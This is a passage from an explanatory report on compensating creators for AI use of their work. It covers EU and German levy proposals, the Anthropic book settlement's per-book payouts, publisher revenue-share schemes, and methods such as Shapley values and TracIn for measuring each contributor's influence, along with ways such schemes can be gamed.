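Some opponents argue that creators are owed nothing for training. Matthew Sinclair told a UK Parliament committee that AI models learn from publicly available information as people do, and that learning shouldn't require payment. He accepted that licences have a place when copyrighted material appears in a model's output or a distinctive dataset adds value.

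European law may support part of this view. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice considered a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He thought the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing indicated that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. In his view, training involves copying works, but the exception for data mining can cover it, and he found "no unreasonable prejudice to the rightholders". The opinion doesn't bind the court.

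Payment for lawful use isn't unusual, however. British libraries lend books legally, and the government still pays the authors. Private copying levies exist because the law permits the copying. A legislature could likewise allow training and attach a charge to it. The opinion does weaken the argument that the levy compensates for harm. If training causes rights holders no unreasonable harm, supporters would do better to argue that creators deserve a share of the gains, or that society needs to keep paying for new work.

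That second argument also affects how to answer the objection that levy payments barely reflect what each person contributed. A loose connection to past contributions does little damage if the aim is to fund new work, but it is a serious fault if the aim is to pay people for what a company took from them. In that case, a fund divided by sales would mostly give more money to people the market already pays well. Supporters can reply that precise measurement might cost more than it is worth. GVL's rule is a sensible standard because it permits approximations only where a society can't establish individual shares by adequate means.

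### Germany's charge on AI output

The German government wants AI companies to pay for generating content in the EU that competes with human work (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*). The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said the charge should apply even if no existing work is recognisable in the output. EU law would cover generating content in the EU wherever the company had trained its model. In a case between GEMA and the music generator Suno, a Munich court had applied US law to training in the United States.

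Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rights holders who made their works available for training at no charge. Others could opt out and negotiate their own licences, a right to refuse that Open Future would remove for public content. But if X opted out of the $30 fund while the levy stayed the same, Y and Z would share the whole $30. A pro-rata split by texts would give Y $27 instead of $5.40, and a developer that also licensed X's work would pay for it twice. Lowering the levy whenever someone opted out would prevent both problems, but someone would have to estimate how much X's work was worth.

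Cornelißen points out that the plan doesn't settle what counts as competing content. An AI-generated advertisement probably does, but computer code might not. Collecting societies, which promoted the idea earlier, would gain a large new source of money to administer. The government itself warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less widely available.

### The European Commission's consultation

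The European Commission asked for views on copyright and AI between September 29 and November 3, 2026, according to its *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*. The consultation also covered live-event piracy, payments to performers and music producers, and scientific research. In an earlier call for evidence, the Commission said it wanted to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI companies to use protected work.

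Germany and 14 other states, including France, Poland and Spain, want quick action and on November 20 asked for a legislative proposal, according to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026). On December 3, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that 13 countries backed a German-led call to make AI companies pay creators.

The Commission has not published a draft. Its work programme lists a package touching on copyright for the second quarter of 2027, and Cornelißen notes that it is unclear whether the package will include the German plan. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the text, so payments from a European levy are unlikely before 2028.

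## The Anthropic book settlement

In November 2026, American authors began to receive money from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, while European governments were still asking for a draft law. The payments came from the settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action that three authors brought in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the authors and publishers who owned the rights to them.

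The money compensates copyright owners for the pirated downloads of their books. It isn't a share of AI revenue or, strictly speaking, a payment for training. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on legally acquired books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but that the piracy was not. After that, the owners could sue as a class only over the downloads. Fortune (2026) described the pirated books as training material for Claude, but Anthropic told the court that it had not trained any commercially released model on the two datasets.

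### From $1.5 billion to a payment per book

The fund, minus costs, is divided equally among the claimed books. The deductions come from the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed on July 20, 2026.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500.0 million |
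| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million |
| Lawyers' past expenses | $2.6 million |
| Reserve for future costs, mainly administration | $18.2 million |
| Awards to the three plaintiffs who led the case | $0.045 million |
| Left for owners | $1,377.5 million |
| Payment for each of 440,490 claimed books | about $3,127 |

The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and later for $187.5 million. The judge instead valued their hours at $27.1 million and multiplied that by 3.75 to reward the risk they took and the result they won. Compared with the first request, her decision added about $450 to the payment for each book.

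The number of claims mattered even more. Owners had claimed 264,809 books by March 19, 2026, and 440,490 by April 16, after the deadline, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), an update from a blog that warns authors about scams. The Authors Guild calculated that each book would have earned about $4,876 at the lower number of claims. With the same deductions, the higher number gives about $2,931, or 40% less.

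The money for unclaimed books goes to the other claimants rather than back to Anthropic, as Cader (2025) reported in *More Anthropic Settlement Documents and Answers Take Shape*. Owners claimed 91.3% of the 482,460 listed books, an unusually high rate for a class action. If they had claimed all of them, the payment would have been about $2,855 per book.

Anthropic is paying in instalments. *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that it had deposited $1.05 billion by September and that the account had earned nearly $25 million in interest. The first payment is $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the total. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website scheduled it for the week of November 23, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that authors received the money that week. The first round cost less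 than the roughly $971 million needed to pay for every claimed book, because it leaves out books whose claimants disagree. Anthropic owes the last $450 million within 30 days of its stock market flotation in mid-November.

### Dividing the payment between author and publisher

Most of the listed books have more than one owner. An author who licensed a book to a publisher in return for royalties still counts as a "beneficial" owner, so both the author and the publisher have a claim. For trade and university-press books, the default split is half each. The lawyers proposed a default because nobody could review every contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025). Either side can reject the default and claim the share it believes the contract provides.

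Textbooks and other works from educational publishers have no default split between author and publisher, and their contracts usually don't specify how to divide money from an infringement case. Some publishers have claimed 85% to 100%, according to the Textbook and Academic Authors Association's *Next Steps in Bartz v Anthropic Settlement* (2026).

| Author's position | Author's payment per book |
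|---|---|
| Self-published, or has recovered the rights | $3,127 |
| Shares with a publisher under the default | $1,564 |
| One of two co-authors under the default | $782 |
| Textbook author whose publisher receives 90% | $313 |

The definition of an educational book therefore matters, because moving a book from the default to a 90% publisher share costs its author about $1,250. A *For Dummies* author, commenting on Writer Beware, quoted the publisher Wiley as classing the guides as education works because of their "instructive nature". The author objected that ordinary bookshops sell them, while the settlement's definition refers to educational and professional markets.

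### Why every book earns the same

The payment is flat mainly because US law lets a court award damages for each work, from $200 to $150,000, without proof of what the owner lost. The owners' claims were therefore already based on the number of works. The judge noted that the payment of about $3,000 per work is four times the $750 minimum that courts most often award.

A flat payment also avoids the need to measure how much a book influenced a model. In this case the pirated copies may have had no influence on Anthropic's released models, since the company denied training those models on them. Even when a company admits using a book, experts could spend years disputing its influence.

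As a result, the settlement is cheap to administer. The reserve for future costs is 1.2% of the fund, or about $41 per claimed book, while the German society VG WORT's costs were about 9% of its domestic revenue. Adding legal costs brings the settlement's total to 8.2%, much closer to VG WORT's share, but that total includes the cost of winning the money as well as dividing it.

But the rule doesn't adjust for length, sales or quality. A 30-page picture book earns as much as a 1,000-page history, and a novel that sold 50 copies earns as much as a bestseller. If X, Y and Z from the running example each had one book on a list, each would receive $10 of the $30, even though subscribers used X's work 80 times and Z's twice.

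Owners who thought their books were worth more could leave the settlement and sue separately. Only 350 opted out properly and on time, for 1,802 books, or 0.4% of the list. Some of the others may have stayed even though they considered equal payments unfair, because a separate lawsuit is expensive and they could lose.

### Books left off the list

To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. If a book is registered within five years, courts presume that the facts on the registration certificate are correct, including who owns the book. Meeting the other deadline lets the owner seek damages without proving a loss.

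These tests made the case easier to bring, but they have little to do with whether Anthropic copied a book. According to Faisal, the plaintiffs accused the company of downloading more than seven million books. The list covers less than 7% of that number, partly because the lawyers removed duplicates. They also removed foreign editions, which often lack an ISBN or a US registration, according to the Authors Guild. The judge overruled a group of objectors that included eight Italian publishers.

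Some authors missed out because their publishers had failed to register their books as promised. Macmillan offered to pay its affected authors what they had lost. Translators who gave up all rights for a lump sum could also miss out, since they are neither legal nor beneficial owners.

Registration also determined what counted as one work. At a May hearing, a class member complained that some of her registration numbers covered several books but each counted as a single work, according to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026). An author would receive about $31,270 for ten short novels registered separately but $3,127 for ten registered together.

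Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the strongest objections came from people outside the settlement. The judge held that they had no standing to object, but had given up no rights and could still sue over books missing from the list. That right is worth much less to an author who registered her copyright too late, because she would have to prove a loss.

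### How a closed list prevents identity splitting

Flat payments are normally easy to exploit. Suppose a fund divides $30 equally among everyone who registers. If X and Y register once each and Z registers under eight names, each name receives $3 and Z collects $24.

| Creator | Closed list of three | Open list, Z uses eight names |
|---|---|---|
| X | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| Y | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| Z | $10.00 | $24.00 |

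With n other recipients, someone who uses k names receives this amount from a pool P:

R = P × k / (k + n)

In a large fund, the added names are a small fraction of the total, so each earns almost a full share. If the Anthropic fund had accepted new books, one more would have earned about $3,127 and lowered the payment for every other book by less than a cent. Someone who added 10,000 AI-written books would have collected about $30.6 million and lowered the other payments by only 2%. Michael Smith's supplier had offered him up to 10,000 songs in a month.

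Checking identities would stop Z from posing as eight people, but one real person could still submit eight books. An open fund that pays per work also needs to check the works, for instance by requiring evidence that readers wanted them.

The settlement avoided both problems because nobody could change the facts that made a book eligible. Anthropic finished downloading by August 10, 2022, and the parties completed the list in September 2025. An author who heard about the money and split a novel into ten parts would have gained nothing. Authors who had published in many small parts years earlier did benefit, but they couldn't have known they would.

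A closed list works well for a single payment for past copying. A levy paid every year would have to admit new works, and people would start producing works to get on the next list. Closing the list keeps out invented books, but it also permanently excludes real ones that someone overlooked.

### Disputed and false claims

The list prevented people from claiming invented books, but they could still claim books that belonged to others. In September 2026, the settlement's administrator began showing claimants what everyone else had claimed for each title. Many authors found mistakes, which Writer Beware collected in a post it updated until November.

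Some publishers had claimed half or all of the money for books whose rights had returned to the author. Others had claimed all of it for books still in print when they should have taken the default. Kensington's chief executive blamed a misunderstanding over the form for claiming many titles at once. Some publishers told the administrator that they had meant to choose the default, and it changed their claims. HarperCollins corrected its claims on books it no longer controlled, according to authors who checked.

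A publisher can sometimes have a valid claim to a book it no longer controls. The Authors Guild argues that the claim depends on who owned the rights on the download date. An author who recovered the rights before August 10, 2022, should usually receive the full payment, but a publisher that still held them then may be entitled to half.

Authors also found literary agencies listed for a 15% to 25% share, although agents don't own the books they sell. Several agencies denied claiming anything, and one agent suggested that publishers had copied the names from the payment details in contracts. Other cases looked more like fraud. One author reported that a stranger had claimed 100% of every title she had on the list.

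When claims conflict, the administrator withholds payment while the claimants exchange documents and try to agree. It extended this period from 30 to 60 days. If they can't agree, a court-appointed Special Master decides, with no right of appeal. An author can answer a stranger's claim with a registration certificate or contract, so a false claim is more likely to delay her payment than to prevent it.

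The danger is greater when the real owner doesn't notice. Writer Beware's author found claims she disputed on a page that listed her books as having no disagreements. By April, about 42,000 listed books were still unclaimed, and a stranger who claimed one would have faced no competing claim. The administrator could still compare the claimant's name with the copyright registration, but an honest claim could also look suspicious if a name had changed, the author had died or the publisher had been sold.

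Corrections were slow because staff had to review each one by hand, and claimants found the same errors when they logged in again. *Anthropic Settlement* (Powers, 2026) described seven books that the website still marked as disputed after author and publisher had agreed. In October, the textbook authors' association complained to the judge that the process was confusing, faulty and biased toward publishers (PayAuthors, *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge*, 2026). By then, the two sides in the lawsuit had asked her to approve clearer instructions (PayAuthors, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 2026).

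Delay can also lead authors to accept less. One firm offered them up to $1,500 in cash per book for the right to collect that book's payment. That is close to what an author would receive under the default, but less than half of what a sole owner is due.

These problems would also arise under a rule that paid by sales or influence, since someone would still have to establish who owned each book. Such a rule would also require valuing each book, which a flat payment avoids.

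### Concentration by owner

Equal payments per book give more to owners with more books. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and would receive about $21 million at half of $3,000 per title, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). That is about 1.5% of the money left for owners. An author with one book on the list would receive about $1,564 under the default split. Vincent and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a flat sum per review.

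If every claimed book had a publisher and used the default split, publishers would receive about $689 million. Self-published books and books whose rights have returned to their authors reduce that amount, while textbook publishers' larger shares increase it.

A flat payment favours publishers with thousands of slow-selling titles, such as academic monographs, while payment by sales would favour those with a few bestsellers. In the example with an open list, Z would collect the same $24 if all eight entries were real books, because the formula pays the same for a large catalogue as for a set of invented names.

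A cap per owner would spread the money more widely. VG WORT's limit for authors, 0.1% of the pool, would be about $1.4 million here. A publisher would reach that with roughly 880 half-shares. But Bloomsbury could have sued over each of its books, so a cap would have given it a strong reason to opt out.

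## Paying for measured use in AI answers and models

The Anthropic settlement pays the same amount for every book, so nobody had to measure what any book contributed. A company that pays for use does have to measure it, and how hard this is depends on when its AI system uses the work. The operator of a search chatbot can log every web page the chatbot opens while answering a question, but training a model on the same pages leaves no comparable record.

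### Perplexity's revenue shares

Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a $5-a-month subscription called Comet Plus in August 2025, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut*. It promised participating publishers 80% of the revenue and keeps the other 20% to cover computing. It also set aside a starting pool of $42.5 million, partly from its more expensive subscriptions, which include Comet Plus at no extra charge. The publishers' share of each Comet Plus subscription is $4 a month, so Comet Plus alone would need about 885,000 subscribers for a full year to raise that much for publishers.

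Comet Plus pays each publisher a share based on how many visits its content attracts, either from search results in Perplexity's Comet browser or from articles that the browser's AI assistant highlights. This is a pro-rata rule that counts visits instead of plays. Perplexity doesn't appear to have published what individual publishers have earned.

An earlier Perplexity scheme, from 2024, counted citations instead. According to Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers' share of ad revenue*, a publisher received a percentage of the revenue from any ad shown with an answer that cited one of its pages, and twice that percentage if the answer cited two. Perplexity capped the total that publishers could receive per answer, and two publishing executives said the cap was 25%.

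If the rate were 5% per page, publishers would receive 20% of the ad revenue from an answer with four citations. Eight citations would bring their share to 40%, which is over the cap, so Perplexity would have to cut the rate to about 3.1% per page. Each answer is its own small pool, so someone who asks thousands of questions can't redirect the money from other people's questions. This goes one step further than the user-centric rule, which separates money by user.

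### Yahoo's collective licence

In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit formerly called the RSL Collective. More than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms launched the collective, according to Schwartz (2026) in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*. Yahoo pays a blanket fee to use members' content in Scout, its AI search engine.

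The fee is a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows, so a start-up would pay a smaller share than a large company. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, declined to say how much Yahoo pays. It also cites an estimate by the consultancy Mather Economics that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. That would be $3 to $7 of a $20 subscription, compared with 20 to 30 cents under Mistral's proposed levy. The estimate comes from an economic model, not from signed contracts.

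Leeds compares the licence to Spotify but says that online content varies more than songs do, so the collective gives some uses more weight than others. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes the factors, which include whether the AI product retrieved the content, used it for grounding (basing an answer on it or checking an answer against it), displayed it or credited the publisher. A page that Scout used only to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results that Scout displayed and credited to the Associated Press.

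Yahoo may also receive part of the licence fee it pays. WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026) lists Yahoo, Reddit, Wikipedia and USA Today among the publishers that the collective already represented in April. If Yahoo's articles accounted for 10% of the weighted use in Scout, Yahoo could recover up to 10% of its fee, which would give it a reason to make Scout favour those articles.

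### What publishers have received

The most detailed payment figures come from a Google pilot that pays websites when their pages shape its AI answers. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) summarises reporting by the news site The Information. One early participant earns more than $1 million a year. A later one had received $50,000 to $60,000 in total, and several smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months. Even if one of those smaller sites earned $1,000 in six months, the early participant would earn at least 500 times as much per year.

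Google pays only when a page contributes significantly while the model is generating the answer. It pays nothing for a page that confirms a fact or for a link it adds afterwards, even though readers can see the link. A page that confirms a fact might earn a small amount under the collective's licence.

Some participants don't know how Google calculates their payments, which rise and fall without explanation. They can't check the figures, and Kindle authors can't check Amazon's bonuses either. Several larger publishers have stayed out, hoping for a better offer, much like the artists with good alternatives in Alaei and colleagues' model. Even so, Google was expanding the scheme in September 2026, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026).

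Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, reports that direct deals with AI companies are worth up to $50 million a year and go mostly to the biggest publishing groups. At $0.001 a page, a publisher would need AI companies to fetch 50 billion pages a year to earn $50 million. The choice of allocation rule therefore matters most to publishers too small to negotiate alone.

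### Dividing the money from AI answers

An operator that logs the sources behind each answer can also record which account asked the question. It then has the same information as a streaming service and can use either the pro-rata or the user-centric rule.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cam each pay $10 for an AI search service, and the service passes on the whole $30. Ann's answers use pages from X 80 times, Ben's use pages from Y 10 times, and Cam's use pages from Y 8 times and from Z twice. The service displays and credits Y's pages but uses X's and Z's only to check facts. In the first two columns of payments, every use counts equally. In the last two, a displayed page counts five times as much as a fact check, a weight chosen only for illustration.

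| Creator | Pro-rata | User-centric | Weighted pro-rata | Weighted user-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $24.00 | $10.00 | $13.95 | $10.00 |
| Y | $5.40 | $18.00 | $15.70 | $19.52 |
| Z | $0.60 | $2.00 | $0.35 | $0.48 |

The weights reduce X's payment by about $10 under pro-rata but don't change it under the user-centric rule, because Ann's answers use only X's pages. Whoever sets the weights has less power when each user's money is separate. The weights still affect how Cam's $10 is divided between Y and Z, cutting Z's payment by three quarters.

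The user-centric formula can't divide the fee of a subscriber who uses nothing, which would be a bigger problem for AI than for music. If Dan also pays $10 but only asks the chatbot to shorten his own emails, his answers use no sources. Few people pay for a music service and play nothing, but many people use chatbots for tasks that need no web page. A user-centric AI fund would need a separate rule for fees like Dan's, such as giving them to the people whose work trained the model.

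### Why training leaves no record of use

A model's weights, unlike the weights discussed above, are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts them slightly after each batch of text. A sentence from X's novel may change millions of weights, and later texts change the same weights again. Every user's answers depend on the same set of numbers, and nothing marks which part came from X.

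The pro-rata and user-centric rules can pay a contributor X the same amount. Suppose someone estimates that X supplied a fraction aᵢ of the model's value and applies that fraction to every user. Under the user-centric rule, X receives p × aᵢ from each user's fee p. These payments add up to P × aᵢ, where P is the whole pool, and X receives the same amount under the pro-rata rule. The rules differ only if someone estimates X's influence separately for each user's answers.

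Information about who owns training data is often lost before training begins. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% omitted licence information. They also collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals. Only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those six had a public revenue figure, which was $2,500. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

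OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* argues that publishers lose control and attribution as soon as someone copies their content to a model's server. It proposes systems that let publishers govern each use. Such systems could make future use easier to count, but they can't recover a record of past use for existing models.

### Shapley values

Without a record, one can ask how much worse the model would have been without a contributor. The usual way to turn that question into payments is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It pays each contributor the average amount they add, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined:

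φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S plus i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is contributor i's payment, S is the set of contributors who joined before i, and v is the revenue from a model trained on the work of a given set of contributors. Suppose a developer knew what it would earn from every combination of X, Y and Z.

| Work used for training | Revenue |
|---|---|
| X only | $18 |
| Y only | $12 |
| Z only | $6 |
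| X and Y | $24 |
| X and Z | $24 |
| Y and Z | $18 |
| X, Y and Z | $30 |

X and Y overlap, so together they bring in $24, less than the $30 sum of their separate values. X adds $18 if it joins before Y and $12 if it joins after. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so X receives the average, $15. Y adds $12 if it joins before X and $6 if it joins after, so it receives $9. Z always adds $6, so it receives $6. The payments add up to $30, the total that all three bring in together.

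A simpler method would remove one contributor at a time from the full set. It would credit X with $12, Y with $6 and Z with $6, and leave the remaining $6 unassigned, because X and Y can partly replace each other.

Parallel Web Systems, a company that supplies AI agents with access to the web, pays for measured use in AI answers rather than in training. Its Index platform, launched in May 2026, estimates how much each source contributed to an agent's completed task and how valuable the task was, according to Fortune, which is a member of the platform. A source should earn more if other sources can't replace it or if agents use it for more valuable work. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, instead lets a site charge AI crawlers a flat price per request.

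Measuring use is easier for Index than for a training fund, because Index can in principle run a task again without one of the sources. But an agent may consult hundreds of sources for one task, and even ten sources give 1,024 combinations to compare.

### The cost of measuring a whole model

Calculating exact Shapley values for training data means training a model on every combination of contributors' data. That takes seven models for three contributors and more than a million for twenty. A real fund could have millions of contributors.

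Researchers can sample some of the possible orders, but the error falls slowly as the sample grows. In the example, X adds either $18 or $12, each $3 from its average of $15. With nine sampled orders, the typical error in X's payment would be $1. Reducing it to 10 cents would take 900 orders.

Chance differences between training runs make small contributions even harder to detect. Suppose the revenue from a model varies by about $1 million from one run to another on identical data, and a novel adds $3,000. The developer would learn almost nothing about the novel's contribution by comparing one model trained with it and one trained without it. The developer would need more than 200,000 such pairs to reduce the typical error in the estimate to $3,000.

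The average marginal effect, or AME, requires training fewer models. Jinkun Lin and colleagues presented it in 2022 in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions via Randomized Experiments*. They train models on random subsets of the data and record how each model behaves. A regression then estimates how much each item's presence changes the result on average. If the probability of including items is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each model, the AME equals the Shapley value.

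If only k of N items have a large effect, the number of models needed grows in proportion to k × log N, not the number of possible combinations. That helps a researcher find the few texts behind an odd answer. The method suits a payment fund less well because the regression is designed to set small effects to zero. A million contributors who each added a little could all receive nothing, as they could under a minimum like Spotify's. A developer would also still have to train many models.

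A fund could also measure larger groups, such as all news or everything from one publisher. The estimates would be more reliable, but dividing each group's share would then require another rule.

### Influence on a single answer

Influence estimates avoid retraining. TracIn, a 2020 method by Pruthi, Liu, Kale and Sundararajan, looks back at versions of the model saved during training. For each version, it calculates how a training step on a given text would change the weights, and whether that change would make a particular answer more or less likely:

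Iᵢ = Σₛ ηₛ × (gᵢₛ · gₛ)

Here Iᵢ is text i's influence on the answer, s runs over the saved versions, and ηₛ is the size of a training step. The two gradients, gᵢₛ for the text and gₛ for the answer, list how changing each weight would affect them. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, one saved version and a step size of 1. The answer's gradient is (2, 1), X's is (3, 0), Y's is (1, 1) and Z's is (−1, 1). X scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6. By the same calculation, Y scores 3 and Z scores −1, so training on Z's text made this answer less likely. If a $30 pool were divided in proportion to the positive scores, X would receive $20 and Y $10. Z would receive nothing for this answer but might earn something from another. Vincent and colleagues found that the treatment of negative values can strongly affect how concentrated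 the payments are.

For a real model, each list contains billions of numbers, and the calculation covers every training text. Computing the lists for one saved version of the model takes roughly as much work as another pass through the training data. Newer methods need less computation, but they often cover only part of the training process. DataInf, for example, estimates the influence of data used to tune a small set of weights added to an existing model.

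These scores also measure less than Shapley values do. They estimate the effect of a small training step, but not whether the model would have learned the same thing from someone else's text if X's had been missing.

### How copies shift payments

That difference matters when the same data appears twice. Suppose revenue is split by Shapley values, and X submits its work under two names or a stranger submits a copy. The model still brings in $30, because the copy adds no new information.

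| Recipient | No copies | X submits its work twice | A stranger copies X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $16 | $8 |
| Y | $9 | $8 | $8 |
| Z | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Stranger | $0 | $0 | $8 |

X gains $1 by submitting its work twice, because Y is now more likely to join after a version of that work, in which case Y adds only $6. With more copies, X's total approaches $18 and Y's falls towards $6. Z loses nothing, since its work doesn't overlap with X's. If nobody's work overlapped with X's, X would gain nothing by submitting it twice.

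The stranger does much better, collecting $8 for work that added no value, and X loses almost half of its payment. Shapley values give the original and the copy equal credit because a model could have learned the same thing from either. Determining which is the original requires evidence from outside the calculation.

Contributors can exploit TracIn more easily by duplicating their own data. If X's text appears twice and each copy keeps the original's score of 6, X has 12 of the 15 positive points and receives $24 instead of $20.

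In *A Marketplace for Data* (2019), Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar proposed reducing a contributor's Shapley payment when their data closely resembles someone else's. They proved that a strong enough reduction removes the gain from submitting copies. But it also lowers the payment to the person whose data was copied. If the reduction halved both payments in the last column, X and the stranger would receive $4 each, and $8 of the pool would be left over. Two reporters who independently covered the same council meeting could also lose money because their articles were similar.

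Removing duplicates before training costs less, but someone still has to decide which copy to keep.

### Two plans to pay by influence

*GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, Zhang's position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that companies should pay data providers according to their measurable influence on outputs. Zhang says payments should rise with the company's revenue, including advertising revenue, and outsiders should be able to audit them. In Zhang's example, a provider with 20% of the influence on one user's output receives $2 of the $10 that user brings in.

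This is user-centric payment based on estimated influence instead of plays. In the example with two weights, Ann's $10 would be divided according to the influences on her answers, regardless of what Ben and Cam asked. Because the example assigns all $10 to data, nothing would remain for computing or staff if the influence shares added up to 100%. A company would therefore first have to decide what fraction to share, as Perplexity did with its 80%.

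Zhang accepts that the measurement isn't ready and calls for more efficient ways to find the most influential training samples. Finding only the top samples could change who gets paid. Suppose the 100 most influential texts account for 20% of the influence on an answer, and millions of others account for the rest. Dividing the whole payment among those 100 would pay them five times their share and leave the others with nothing.

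Zhang also wants estimates that cover every stage of training, including distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. If X has 20% of the influence on a first model, and that model's output has half of the influence on a second, X's share of the second would be about 10%. An estimate based only on the second model's training data would attribute that 10% to the first model's output rather than to X.

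The slides for the paper list two objections. The first is that fair use permits training without payment, and the second is that a one-time licence is enough. The fair-use ruling in the Anthropic case shows how strong the first can be. The second is stronger when a contributor can negotiate. A one-time fee is certain, while a share based on influence depends on future revenue and on an estimate that the contributor can't easily check.

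Music may be an easier place to start because there are fewer works and collecting societies already know who owns many of them. In July 2026, the Canadian society SOCAN announced a partnership with Musical AI, whose software identifies the licensed works that influenced a piece of AI-generated music. According to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026), the software assesses recordings and compositions separately. The result would resemble a split sheet, the document in which songwriters record who owns what share of a song.

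The partners haven't set up a royalty system yet. They are exploring how to obtain creators' consent, trace influence and report the results. Any such system would have to distinguish influence from resemblance, since many songs share a chord sequence that predates them all. If a generator had also trained on unlicensed songs, software that checked only the licensed ones might credit their owners with someone else's work.

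### Automated queries

Paying for use in answers gives publishers a reason to open fake accounts and ask questions that lead to their own pages. Suppose Comet Plus paid publishers only from its subscriptions and the average subscriber generated 100 paid visits a month. If a fake account cost 20% more than the fee, then by the formula from Yu's model it would break even under pro-rata at 100 × 1.2 / 0.8, or 150 visits a month, which a program could make in minutes. Under user-centric payment, the account would lose money, as it would in streaming, because it could return at most $4 of its $5 fee.

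Activity limits would be harder to set than on a music service. A listener can play only so many songs in a day, but an honest customer who runs ten agent tasks a day, each using 20 sources, would generate 6,000 uses a month. That customer would also direct a large part of other people's money under pro-rata. A per-user cap like Deezer's would limit both problems.

Free accounts remain a weak point, as they are in streaming. Paying a share of each answer's ad revenue, as Perplexity did in 2024, at least prevents fake questions from diverting money earned from other people's questions.

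### Text written to be cited

Publishers can also change their pages so that AI systems use them more often. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this in *GEO* (2024) with 10,000 questions. Adding quotations, statistics and references to a page raised its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. Accurate statistics may help readers, but a publisher could also add invented ones.

Rules against fake accounts don't help here, because the people asking the questions are real. If Z rewrote a page so that it appeared in six of Cam's ten answers instead of two, Z's user-centric payment would rise from $2 to $6, and Y's would fall by $4.

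The unit of payment determines which tricks are profitable, as it did with Kindle books. Paying per cited page rewards splitting an article in two, since an answer may then cite both halves. Under Perplexity's 2024 scheme, that would double the publisher's percentage as long as the answer stayed within the cap. Beyond the cap, part of the gain would come from the other cited publishers. Giving displayed text more weight rewards short passages that a chatbot can quote whole. Google's test is harder to satisfy with just a link, but a persuasive page could still shape an answer even if it were wrong.

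### Copied articles and audits

A site that rewrites a newspaper's investigation can collect the money if the chatbot finds the rewrite first. Paying only registered members makes offenders easier to expel, but members can copy too. Rejecting all duplicates would penalize newspapers that legitimately print the same Associated Press story. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, is a launch partner of Parallel's Index, so an agent's use of a release could earn money even though releases are written to be repeated as widely as possible.

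Few of these defences have had a realistic test. Ghosh and colleagues proved that some rules withstand fake accounts, but tested them on honest music listening, not on AI answers. A proof supports the penalty for similar data. The GEO experiments tested a way to gain citations, not a defence against it. Perplexity, Google and the Internet Licensing Collective have apparently not published evidence of how well their payment rules resist manipulation.

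Outsiders could test them only with access to the records. The RSL Collective, which later became the Internet Licensing Collective, said in evidence to the UK Parliament that no single standard yet covered the whole process from finding rights holders to auditing use. The records are also sensitive because they contain people's questions. An auditor could check a pro-rata payment from a list of sources and uses with no names attached. But checking a user-centric payment requires knowing which answers went to the same account, and a long enough series of questions can reveal who asked them, even without a name.

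## The Alaska Permanent Fund dividend

Paying every resident the same amount doesn't require logging anyone's questions or estimating anyone's influence on a model. Alaska has made such a payment every year since 1982, using the earnings of a fund built from oil revenue. The state only has to decide who counts as a resident and how much to pay. It has mostly handled residency well, but Alaskans have argued about the size of the payment for a decade.

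### From oil money to a yearly cheque

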